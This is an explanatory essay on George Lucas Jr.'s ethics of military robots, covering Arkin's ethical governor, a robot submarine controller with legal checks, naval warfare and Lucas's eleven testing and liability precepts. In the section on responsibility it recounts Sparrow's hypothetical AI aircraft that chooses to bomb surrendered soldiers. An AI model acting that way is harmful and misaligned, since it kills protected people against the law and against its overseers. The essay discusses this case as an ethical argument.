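# George R. Lucas Jr. on the Ethics of Military Robots and Autonomous Weapons

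## George Lucas and the debate over armed robots

George R. Lucas Jr. is an American philosopher who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy and at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California. Since 2010 he has written about the ethics and law of military robots. His main claim is that armed robots must be safe, reliable and compliant with the law of war, but do not need to be moral.

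The debate concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The American Predator and Reaper drones, which made military robots famous, are not autonomous in this sense, because a human crew flies each one by remote control and decides when it fires. But in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey pointed out that most US forces had been planning since 2004 to go beyond remote control. Their plans ran in stages, from a person who approves each attack, to a person who supervises and can step in, to no person.

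### Career and writings

Lucas is Distinguished Chair in Ethics Emeritus at the Naval Academy and professor emeritus of ethics and public policy at NPS, according to the profile *George Lucas* at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. He also held a chair in ethics at the US Naval War College. Besides robots, his books cover anthropologists who work for armies (2009), cyber warfare (2017) and military strategy (2019).

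Lucas was in regular contact with engineers and lawyers through two networks. He belonged to the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER), which connects students and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School with industry and the rest of the Defense Department. He also co-founded and co-directed CETMONS, a consortium on emerging military technologies headquartered at Arizona State University. Its robotics group wrote *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011). Lucas was one of the paper's eleven authors, as was Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose vocabulary Lucas attacked a year later.

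His writing on robots begins with *Postmodern War* (2010), the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. As the issue's editor, he brought many readers both Arkin's case for ethical robots and Sharkey's case against autonomous targeting. He published *Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics* in 2011, and in its abstract, on the philosophy database PhilArchive, he proposes testing the reliability of robots against numerical benchmarks. In 2013 he published a book chapter on engineering and lethal autonomy, and an essay with eleven precepts for developers and users, *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*. *Automated Warfare*, a law-review article, reviews the literature of 2007 to 2013 and includes the robot submarine that became his standard example. He returned to the subject in a monograph, *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*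 (2023), and in *From Future War to Future Peace*, an essay for the spring 2022 issue of the journal *Existenz* that was not published until February 2024.

The clearest short statement of Lucas's view is a one-page piece in the April 2012 CRUSER newsletter. Its argument depends on a few legal terms.

### The law a robot would have to obey

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, governs how armies may fight. It binds every side, whoever started the war, so even troops repelling an invasion may not shoot their prisoners. Much of it is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the protocols states added in 1977.

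Most of the argument about robots turns on two of its rules. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, so a gunner may fire at an enemy tank and may not fire at a farmer's tractor. Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians that the attacker expects would be excessive for the military advantage sought: the chance to destroy one parked army truck does not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it. (Some ethicists also count harm to combatants.)

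Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its units may use force. They are often stricter than the law. For example, a patrol may have orders to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, even where the law would permit it to shoot first.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from how badly soldiers keep these rules. In his paper for the 2010 issue, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Anger roughly doubled the likelihood of misconduct.

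Arkin argues that a robot has no anger and no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots to break the rules less often than people do, though not to be perfect. The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but it provides no evidence that a machine would do better.

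The ethical governor was Arkin's attempt to supply the other half. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine within safe bounds, and Arkin wanted a part that would do the same for a weapon. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, which appeared in March 2012, describe a component bolted on between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It works in this order:

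1. The control software proposes to fire at something.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, for instance that the target lies inside the permitted zone, or that it is close to a medical facility.
3. The governor compares these statements with a stored list of constraints. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, meaning orders that require an attack, come from the rules of engagement alone.
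4. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, if any prohibition applies, or if no obligation does, the governor blocks the shot.
5. If the shot survives, the governor searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anything else. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

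Formally, let *P* be the set of all responses open to the robot and *U* the subset of lethal responses that are unethical, here meaning that they violate a constraint. The governor passes a lethal response ρ only if ρ ∉ *U*. Otherwise it substitutes the null response ∅ (do nothing) or an acceptable alternative, signals the planning software to replan, and notifies the operator which constraint was at stake.

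Arkin's laboratory tested the design in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control software proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another run, the target was a convoy near a hospital and an apartment building. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the strike might still kill the people in a nearby taxi.

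These runs show that the filter works once it has the facts, but not that a robot could get them. The design assumes that targets are identified accurately. Arkin and colleagues conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed that machines would eventually do it better than people.

### Sharkey's warning

Lucas places Sharkey at the opposite extreme from Arkin. Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for international regulation. Lucas reports the objection that software for ever more sophisticated autonomy becomes so complex that it behaves unstably and unpredictably, with probably disastrous results for its operators.

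This is a narrow version of Sharkey's case. His 2010 article had already raised possible breaches of distinction and proportionality, which are legal objections that could apply even to a perfectly predictable machine. Sharkey does also mention unpredictability. In a longer article from the summer of 2012, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he writes that a machine that goes wrong "can go really wrong in a way that no human ever would", but this remark closes a paragraph on proportionality and is not the article's main argument.

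### Lucas's argument

Lucas's April 2012 article, *Autonomy and "Machine Morality"*, responds to a piece in the same newsletter by Emmanuel Goffi, a captain in the French Air Force, and takes its central distinction, between technical and moral autonomy, from him. Technical autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without constant human oversight. Moral autonomy is the ability to choose one's own principles and goals and to answer for them. Goffi traces this idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that an autonomous will gives the law to itself. The word "autonomy" covers both, and people who hear that a weapon is autonomous easily imagine that it has moral autonomy. Lucas saw this ambiguity as a problem. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who defends a ban, also blames much of the confusion in the literature on the difficulty of defining autonomy.

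Lucas then gives a cruise missile and his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as examples of machines with only technical autonomy. Each completes its task and handles obstacles with very little supervision. The missile does not change its mission in flight or object to its target, and the Roomba does not consider whether to shoot a burglar.

He then argues that military robots need no more than this, as long as they work in what he calls highly scripted missions. He describes them as "finite state" machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of conditions it can be in and fixed rules for moving between them, as a vending machine does. People choose the mission and write the script, and the robot follows it. Moral autonomy would add nothing useful to such a machine. Though Lucas doesn't go this far here, a missile that could choose its own goals would be a worse missile.

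Lucas then argues that compliance with the law is "a far simpler domain of behavior to engineer" than ethics. He gives little support for this, but the work of his opponent Arkin provides some. Arkin and colleagues chose a fairly simple logic for the governor precisely because the laws of war and the rules of engagement set out rather clearly what they require and forbid. Lucas concludes that the proper goal is a safe, reliable robot that carries out its assigned mission within the law. He was blunter a year later in the *Precepts* essay: "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical".

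These criticisms count against Arkin less than their tone suggests. In a footnote to one of his essays, Arkin says that he does not use "autonomy" as philosophers do, to mean the possession of free will. His governor is a filter for legal rules, which is close to what Lucas asks for, and the test that Lucas later proposed for lawful robots bears Arkin's name. The remaining complaint is about Arkin's wording, and it is fair, since his project page refers to "an artificial conscience". Brian Green reports in *Robot Morality* that Lucas, speaking at Santa Clara University in 2013, gave a definite no to whether a machine can have a conscience, but answered "maybe" to whether a robot could be designed to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality.

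Sharkey makes the same complaint, with better examples. Arkin had also proposed a "guilt" function for robots, in which a single number rises each time someone reports a violation and the weapon stops firing when the number reaches a threshold. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat, which nobody would call ethical for keeping the residents of a care home warm. He adds that the law requires people to use machines with restraint and does not require the machines themselves to be ethical or humane. Lucas could agree with that, and Sharkey thanks him for comments on a draft. Both think talk of moral machines is a mistake, but Sharkey concludes that states should ban autonomous targeting, and Lucas opposes a ban.

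The script is a substantial answer to the unpredictability objection, because if engineers can list every state of a machine, they can check what it will do in each. But this answer covers only machines of that sort. Lucas seems to have known this, since he granted in the same talk that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable. Calling a machine "reliable" doesn't settle the matter either. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. *Responsible AI Symposium*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes drone swarms in which unpredictable behaviour by single drones makes the swarm as a whole more reliable at reaching its objective. That may satisfy a commander,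 but someone who lives under the flight path would want to know what each drone is going to do.

### Does obeying the law take judgement?

The weakest step in Lucas's argument is his claim that compliance with the law of war is easier to build into a machine than ethics. He is right if compliance only requires following rules. But if some of those rules can't be followed without judgement, building a machine that complies with the law involves the same difficulty he wanted to avoid by setting ethics aside.

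Sharkey argues that they do call for judgement. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives on any that is not listed. It follows its script exactly, but it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Better sensors would help, but Sharkey sees a deeper problem in the law itself, which offers nothing a programmer could copy into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention requires the use of common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

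Sharkey divides the proportionality problem in two. The easy problem is limiting the harm from a strike. If the target is near a school with 200 children, software can pick the bomb that kills fifty of them instead of all of them, and the US military already used such software. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any strike at all, and Sharkey holds that only an accountable human commander can decide that. Arkin's governor supports this division. It minimises harm for a given level of "military necessity", but that level is an input. In the simulation with the taxi, the designers had already made the judgment by filling in a table, with invented values, that set how much collateral damage a target of each importance would justify.

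Parts of Sharkey's case are now dated. He thought that even limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, might take up to fifty years, but software that picks out people and vehicles in video is now common. He also suspected that human-level common sense might be computationally intractable, which is harder to maintain now that general-purpose AI systems handle so much everyday reasoning. These systems also pose a problem for Lucas, because they learn their behaviour from data and have no script that an engineer could read. A designer who relies on one for judgement therefore gives up the property that answered the worry about unpredictability.

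Lucas instead proposes making the judgments beforehand. Lawyers and commanders decide what the mission may include, engineers write those limits into the script, and the robot operates only in situations the script can handle. In 2012 he expected the Pentagon's coming policy to take a similar approach, allowing lethal force only on semi-autonomous machines with set missions and human oversight, and at most non-lethal weapons on fully autonomous ones. On that reading, much of his argument concerns machines that are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. He also told the Santa Clara audience, by Green's account, that robots could not handle ground fighting like that in Afghanistan and that militaries would therefore not use them there, a prediction more about military restraint than about robots.

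A judgement made in advance can also become outdated. A planner may decide at noon that attacking a bridge is worth the risk to two civilians. By dusk there are refugees on it, and the enemy column has taken another road. A robot with good cameras can count the refugees, but it would have to understand what the bridge was for to notice that it no longer matters. How often such changes occur depends heavily on where the mission takes place, and Lucas set his own example under the sea, where there are few bystanders.

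## How legal limits are written into a robot submarine's orders

In *Automated Warfare*, Lucas imagines a surveillance mission near the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. A crewed vessel serves as the command centre for several unmanned underwater vehicles, or robot submarines. One of them finds a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for mining and follows it. The foreign submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that a third country administers and that neither submarine is allowed to enter. A human captain would have standing orders to contact headquarters for clearance or else break off the pursuit. Lucas thinks engineers can "relatively easily" program the robot to do the same.

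The example suits Lucas's argument because the robot only needs to detect whether it is about to cross a line on a chart, so technical autonomy is enough to obey the limit. If it stops tracking a submarine needlessly, nobody dies. Many legal limits on weapons are harder to apply, but the example shows what Lucas means by putting the law into a robot's orders.

### The control system

Lucas had an actual design in mind, a control system from the Naval Postgraduate School. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), which he wrote with three others, describes it. His three co-authors did the engineering and had already presented the controller and its ethics checks in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012). The 2013 paper adds the discussion of the law of war and the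 case of the marine sanctuary.

The design copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine, in three layers:

- The execution level works the rudder, the diving planes and the engine in real time, as enlisted sailors do.
- The tactical level combines these actions into behaviours such as holding a course, avoiding obstacles by sonar or searching an area. Its human counterparts are the officers on watch. It also maintains the robot's picture of its surroundings, so a breach of a legal limit would show up here first.
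- The strategic level takes the place of the commanding officer and picks the next task. It does no arithmetic and has no sense of time or place. All it learns from the tactical level is how the current task ended.

The strategic level is a finite state machine, the kind of device Lucas had described in his newsletter article. Each state is a task, and what comes next depends only on whether that task succeeded or failed. The same successes and failures therefore always produce the same sequence of tasks.

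The engineers chose this simple approach after trying a cleverer one. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) recounts that the school's first robot submarine, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with a program meant to reason as a submarine commander would. It worked, but the engineers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome, though neither vehicle carried any ethical checks.

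The orders express legal limits as yes/no questions attached to tasks, such as whether the robot is outside a hazardous area or still within its permitted hours. The answer must be yes before a task starts and remain yes while it runs. A task can have several conditions, but together they must yield a single yes or no. If the answer is no, the task counts as failed, and the controller moves to whatever the orders prescribe for failure. In the sanctuary case, the question for the tracking task would be whether the robot is outside the sanctuary. If it isn't, the robot would either return home or message headquarters.

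### The search-and-sample mission

Brutzman and colleagues demonstrate the method on a mission in which a robot searches two areas, takes an environmental sample and meets a second robot submarine. These are the orders:

| Task | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Go to task 2 | Go to task 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Go to task 3 | Go to task 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Go to task 4 | Go to task 4 |
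| 4. Meet the second robot in Area C | Go to task 5 | Go to task 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

If every mission ran through all five tasks, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of success and failure. The branches reduce that number:

- If the robot searches Area A and gets its sample, three tasks remain, each with two outcomes: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences.
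- If it searches Area A but cannot get the sample, it goes straight to the recovery position: 2 sequences.
- If the search of Area A fails, it skips the sample, and again three tasks remain: 8 sequences.

That makes 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 sequences, few enough for a person to try them all. The tester stands in for the tactical level. The program issues an order, the tester types in whether it succeeded, and the program issues the next one. Testing every sequence is possible only because the orders contain no loops. A mission that could return to an earlier task might have infinitely many sequences, unless a counter or a time limit ended the loop. The legal checks don't add any sequences, because a violation counts as a task failure.

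Rehearsals like this can expose bad orders. When the engineers tested the 2012 version, they began to ask why their own mission sent the robot home after it failed to get a sample in Area A, when it could try Area B. They also asked why the robot shouldn't go home once it had the sample, if that was the purpose of the mission. They concluded that only a higher authority could answer. Under their scheme, a senior specialist approves the orders after such testing and can then be held legally accountable for any errors in them.

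The test depends on people reading its results carefully, and the published example contains a slip. One of its ethical rules sends the robot to task 4, the rendezvous, if it cannot ethically search Area A, but in the printed test log the robot goes to Area B instead. Brutzman and colleagues report that they examined all 19 possible answer sequences for this version, which asks more questions than the one above, and agreed that the constraints were correctly built in. But 19 is the total for the route in the log, and the written rule would give 18. The 2013 paper reprints both the rule and the log. Perhaps someone revised the orders after the test. The slip does no harm in a toy mission, but it matters because the case for this method is that a responsible person can read the orders and know what the robot will do.

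Counting a violation as a failure also means the controller cannot distinguish an area where the robot found nothing from one it was not allowed to enter, though a commander might well want a different response to each. The 2013 paper suggests a third outcome for violations, with its own branch, and the engineers later adopted it.

### What the test leaves out

The rehearsal shows what the robot will do after each yes or no answer, but not whether the answer is correct. A person supplies the answers in the rehearsal, whereas at sea they come from sensors and the software that interprets them. The engineers conceded in 2012 that software could not be expected to make these judgements as well as people. Ten years later, *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) still assumed that a robot can recognise when it is about to breach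 a constraint. Arkin's ethical governor relies on the same kind of assumption, although the 2013 paper presents its system as the practical alternative to his work.

The robot can tell whether it is inside the sanctuary to within its navigation error. When it chooses targets, most of the problem is telling whether a legal limit applies. Brutzman and colleagues write that engineers can straightforwardly program any robot never to target civilians, but in the same sentence they set aside the difficulty of identifying who is a civilian.

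The 2020 report, which the school wrote with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes four missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates, and responding to a hospital ship. In the last mission, an adversary has made the hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. In one variation, the defenders react at once with a robot swarm and attack the ship by mistake. In the other, the orders require a person to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, which prevents the attack. Brutzman and colleagues thus rely on a person to protect the robot against deception, and that person must be reachable when confirmation is needed.

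### War at sea

Lucas examined the harder cases with Robert Sparrow, one of his main opponents. Because they disagree about whether autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) leave that question open in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* and ask what is special about naval war.

They agree that distinction is easier at sea. Far fewer people are there, and sonar and radar distinguish warships from civilian ships better than a robot's sensors distinguish fighters from civilians on land. Hunting submarines is easier still, because few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them, and those few work mostly around oil rigs and undersea cables. Brutzman and colleagues list only the occasional whale, drift nets and perhaps a deep-sea diver such as James Cameron among the other things a robot might meet. Sparrow and Lucas expect that if robots can learn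 distinction anywhere, it will be at sea. Success there would therefore be little evidence that a robot could do the same in a town.

Even at sea, they find four cases in which distinction is hard. A robot must tell an enemy warship from a neutral one, and if the type of ship does not settle this, it must judge from the ship's past movements and behaviour. It must recognise surrender, which crews signal with lights, flags and a less threatening posture. It must notice when a ship is too badly damaged to fight, even if the crew has no means of signalling. It must also judge whether a merchant ship is carrying troops or otherwise helping the enemy's war effort, though it probably cannot board and search the ship.

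Engineers could avoid some of these problems. A robot that attacked only ships that were themselves firing would rarely hit a neutral, but it would be much less useful for striking first or closing off an area. Warships might one day carry a beacon that announces surrender to any robot nearby. Engineers could write each of the four cases into the Naval Postgraduate School's controller as a yes/no question, such as "Has this ship surrendered?", and the controller would handle the answer correctly, but the answer would be hard to obtain.

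What an armed robot submarine must be able to detect depends partly on whether it counts as a vessel or a weapon. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, Sparrow and Lucas regard its destruction as a tragedy but not a crime. Firing on a ship that has already clearly surrendered is a war crime. So if the robot submarine is a weapon, like the torpedo, the officer who sends it out needs to judge the situation only when launching it. If it is a vessel, it must be able to recognise a surrender itself. Legal writers increasingly class the larger autonomous craft as vessels.

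Treating the robot as a weapon brings other problems. It might hunt for days before it attacks, and Sparrow and Lucas suspect that a judgement made at launch would no longer be good enough by then. A roaming armed robot also resembles a drifting mine, and international law forbids drifting mines that stay live for more than an hour. An American mine called CAPTOR offers a precedent for allowing such a robot. It is moored in deep water and releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of an enemy submarine, and it had been in use since 1979 without much protest. But CAPTOR stays in one place, is known as a weapon against submarines, and had killed no civilians by the time they wrote. A robot that roamed the sea and attacked surface ships could frighten merchant crews into staying in port, even if the danger to them was tiny, and this would interfere with freedom of navigation.

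In 2012 Lucas used the cruise missile, which is plainly a weapon, as his model of a scripted machine. But another of his examples, the Naval Postgraduate School's system, imitates a whole submarine, including its captain, and it would be odd to give a machine the captain's job without the captain's duties.

One of those duties is to rescue people lost at sea, whatever their nationality, if a ship has the means and can do so without endangering itself and those on board. The duty persists in wartime, since an enemy sailor in the water is no longer a combatant, though no ship has to stop in the middle of a battle. Cruise missiles aren't expected to pick up survivors, but a large robot submarine could carry inflatable rafts or emergency beacons. Because it has no crew to endanger, its duty might be stricter than a crewed ship's. But a robot without rafts may have no duty at all, so a navy could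 escape the obligation by leaving them out. Sparrow and Lucas raise the possibility that sending out such a vessel would be unethical.

Sparrow and Lucas disagree about proportionality. Sparrow holds that weighing harm against military advantage takes a detailed understanding of how the world works, which machines were unlikely to have for the foreseeable future. Lucas is less pessimistic, and sees the possibility that machines could improve on people's limited judgement as an important part of their promise. Some of the weighing is simpler at sea, because there are fewer civilians and fewer units in a battle. But they also count the deaths of enemy combatants and damage to the marine environment, which matter ethically even where the law does not require counting them. Environmental damage is hard to weigh because wind and tides scatter the debris, and someone has to decide what a coral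 reef or a spawning ground is worth. Taking all this into account, they jointly conclude that computers lacked the necessary knowledge and reasoning and would probably continue to lack them.

Lucas's hope is also hard to reconcile with the system he helped to present. That system requires every constraint to be a question with a definite answer, but the 2013 paper calls the concerns behind proportionality "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable", so a machine would have to do more than follow a script to weigh them better than people do.

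### Asking for permission under water

The obvious remedy for these difficulties, as in the sanctuary case, is for the robot to ask a human when in doubt. Sparrow and Lucas consider a rule under which a robot consults a supervisor whenever the risk of attacking the wrong target passes a set threshold. This assumes that the robot can estimate its own risk of error, which may be no easier than identifying the target. In the hospital ship case, a robot that relied on the false signals would underestimate that risk and not ask.

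Remote supervision can make a submarine easier to detect. A submarine is valuable largely because the enemy does not know where it is, or that it is there at all. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submarine usually has to come near the surface or send up an antenna to communicate with headquarters, and anything it transmits may give away its position. Sparrow and Lucas therefore hold that an unmanned submarine must be able to operate autonomously to be effective. They think supervision could work against an enemy that cannot jam signals or attack the communications network, but that it is unlikely to be attractive in the longer term. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the engineers' online repository for the project, links the work to a strategy of stealthy, minimal communication and notes that distance and long missions limit the operator's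 control.

One argument for making the robot ask permission before attacking rests on the rules of naval warfare, which require attackers to take all feasible precautions to establish what they are attacking. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to their own crew. Because a robot submarine has no crew, it could be required to switch on its active sonar, surface for a better look or wait for permission, even if this exposed it to attack. In its strongest form, the argument implies that fully autonomous attacks are unethical.

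Sparrow and Lucas offer two replies. The first is that a precaution that would probably get the vessel destroyed in battle is arguably not feasible, whether or not anyone is on board. The second is that friendly forces may be relying on the robot, so losing it could lead to deaths elsewhere. The second reply is stronger, but it depends on the mission. A robot that guards a convoy protects people, while one that watches a seabed survey may protect nobody in particular. The robot in Lucas's example could therefore risk surfacing to ask about the sanctuary. But the submarine it was following might be gone before the answer arrived, in which case asking would have had the same result as breaking off.

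## The eleven precepts of 2013 on testing, use and liability

Whether a navy may send out such a robot at all, how well the robot must perform first, and who answers for its mistakes are questions that go beyond war at sea. Lucas proposed general rules for them in his 2013 *Precepts* essay, which appeared in the *Utah Law Review*. He offered the rules as a summary of what the opposing camps already accepted, and invited readers to correct them. Precepts 1 to 4 concern the mission and its risks, Precept 5 sets the test a robot must pass, Precept 6 keeps people in charge, and Precepts 7 to 11 deal with care, liability, testing and training:

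1. A lawful and justified mission remains so when robots replace the people who carried it out. The exceptions are weapons that treaties already prohibit, that cause needless suffering, or that are *mala in se* (evil in themselves, like biological weapons).
2. On such missions, we owe our own troops and security agents every possible reduction of risk.
3. We owe our opponents no such protection, and no equality of weapons.
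4. Those who carry out the mission must use whichever available means promises the closest compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.
5. A robot may work beside people or replace them if it can be shown to obey the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably and consistently as people do in similar circumstances. Lucas calls this the Arkin test.
6. A robot may not decide on a lethal attack without human oversight, and its operators remain accountable.
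7. Developers must comply with Precepts 1 to 5 and test rigorously. If they do so in good faith, their work is lawful and justified.
8. Some robots will malfunction anyway. Product liability law then applies, with full and fair compensation for wrongful death, injury and damage.
9. Developers who wilfully disregard the precepts, skip tests or falsify results should face prosecution, if necessary for war crimes.
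10. Testers must set numerical benchmarks of human performance in advance, for the conditions in which the robot will work, and the robot must meet or exceed them.
11. Everyone who develops, buys or uses military robots must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts and sign a copy. Anyone who fails to do so becomes liable under Precept 9.

Precept 7 binds developers only to Precepts 1 to 5, so a developer could meet its standard of due care without designing for human oversight. Precept 8 refers to the due-care rule as Precept 6 instead of 7. Perhaps Lucas added the rule on human authority late and forgot to update the cross-references.

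In Precept 3, Lucas responds to the objection that killing from a distance with drones is unfair by saying that war is not a jousting match. In a footnote he denies that he is rejecting the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties whatever their cause. But he presumes in the precept that the opponents are acting illegally and unjustifiably, and his examples are the Taliban, al-Qaeda and drug cartels. That presumption is hard to apply to two regular navies watching each other near a disputed island.

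### From permission to duty

The Arkin test by itself only permits a military to use a robot, but combined with Precepts 2 and 4 it can oblige the military to do so. Suppose a robot boat can guard a harbour entrance and attacks the wrong vessel less often than crewed patrols do. The test permits the navy to use it. Under Precept 2, the navy owes its sailors the reduction in risk, and under Precept 4 it must use the means that best complies with the law. If the navy sends sailors anyway, it wrongs both them and the fishermen they may shoot by mistake. Lucas himself concludes that using a robot is "morally required" where the robot is expected to both reduce risk to people and comply better with the law.

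Lucas says less about cases in which a robot provides only one of the two benefits. If it protects the sailors but complies with the law only as well as they do, Precept 5 leaves the choice open, though the words "every possible" in Precept 2 suggest a duty to use it. A robot might also comply better but put its own side at greater risk, for example by holding its fire longer while friendly troops are under attack. Precept 4 then favours using the robot, Precept 2 counts against it, and Lucas does not rank the two precepts.

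The wording also sets two standards of evidence. Permission depends on what developers can show about the robot, whereas the duty arises from what its performance "promises", and manufacturers promise a great deal. A military can hardly have a duty to do what it is not yet permitted to do, so the demonstration has to come first.

### Measuring a robot against people

Lucas traces the Arkin test to his 2011 article on industry and compares it to the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a judge cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. The analogy is loose, because a judge can form an opinion of a machine's conversation in an afternoon, while the Arkin test compares how often people and robots make mistakes, which takes many trials if mistakes are rare.

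Lucas gives no figures, so the rates here are invented. Suppose that people attack an unlawful target in 2% of the situations in which they could make that mistake. Testers put a robot through *n* independent situations of the same kind, and it makes no mistakes. If the robot were really no better than people, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.98ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the robot errs less often, the testers need that chance to be below 5%:

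0.98ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

They therefore need 149 faultless trials. If people err only 0.1% of the time, the number rises to 2,995. Dividing 3 by the human error rate gives a quick approximation. Showing that a robot outperforms people takes more trials when people make fewer errors.

Requiring a clean record can also fail a robot that makes fewer mistakes than people. A robot that erred 1% of the time, half as often as people, would have only about a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a mistake. Testers could allow one mistake, but they would then need 236 trials to reach the same confidence.

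The human error rate is uncertain too. If people made ten mistakes in 500 exercises, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 4%. If it were 1%, the robot would need 299 faultless trials instead of the 149 needed at 2%. Records from real battles would be less reliable, because the parties dispute what happened. The survey of American troops in Iraq that Arkin relies on measured attitudes and reported misconduct, not the share of attacks that broke the law. The testers also have to count the lawful targets that the robot fails to attack, because a robot that never fired would make no unlawful attacks.

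The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 149 robots with identical software all respond correctly to the same scene, the testers may have learned no more than they would from one robot. Robots in use can also share a fault. Different soldiers make different mistakes, but if a thousand robots all mistake a certain type of ambulance for a troop carrier, they will do so wherever it appears, even if their average error rate is low.

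Trials are also weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in conditions unlike those of the test. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, concedes in a paper on autonomous weapons that whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war may depend heavily on where it operates, what its targets are and how long it acts alone. Lucas allows for this, since Precept 10 ties the benchmarks to "the conditions of anticipated use". But an enemy has good reason to create conditions that nobody anticipated. In the Naval Postgraduate School's scenario, for example, the adversary makes a hospital ship emit the signals of a warship.

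Machine learning makes these problems harder. Engineers can test every sequence of outcomes in a short scripted mission, but not every image a camera might record. A program may also learn a cue that works only on the test range. For example, if all the enemy trucks in its training images stood on sand, it may partly be recognising sand. Each time developers retrain the program, they produce a new one, so the old results apply only in part. Retraining also gives a bad design more chances to pass by luck. If a developer retrained a robot after every failure, but each version still erred 2% of the time, no better than people, the chance that at least one version had passed a fresh set of 149 trials would exceed one half by the fourteenth attempt. Precept 10 requires testers to set the benchmark in advance. It would be stronger if it also required them to report every failed attempt.

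### Who answers for a robot's mistakes?

Even a well-tested robot will sometimes kill people it should have spared. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody could then fairly be blamed. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that it has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime.

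Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer of the danger, and a machine that learns from experience can do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But shells do not choose their targets. The more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
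- The machine itself can be responsible only if people can punish it, which in Sparrow's view requires that it can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be fully responsible. He argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

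Sparrow does not apply his objection to the weapons of 2007, which he regards as similar to other long-range weapons that can go astray. It therefore has little force against the scripted robots that Lucas recommended in 2012. It applies to machines that learn and choose, which the Arkin test does not exclude.

Lucas agrees that a machine cannot be guilty, because it has no beliefs or intentions. He argues that the law already allows people to be held to account for reckless or negligent design, manufacture and use. Under Precepts 8 and 9, victims receive compensation if a robot malfunctions even though its developers took due care, while developers who were reckless or falsified their tests face prosecution.

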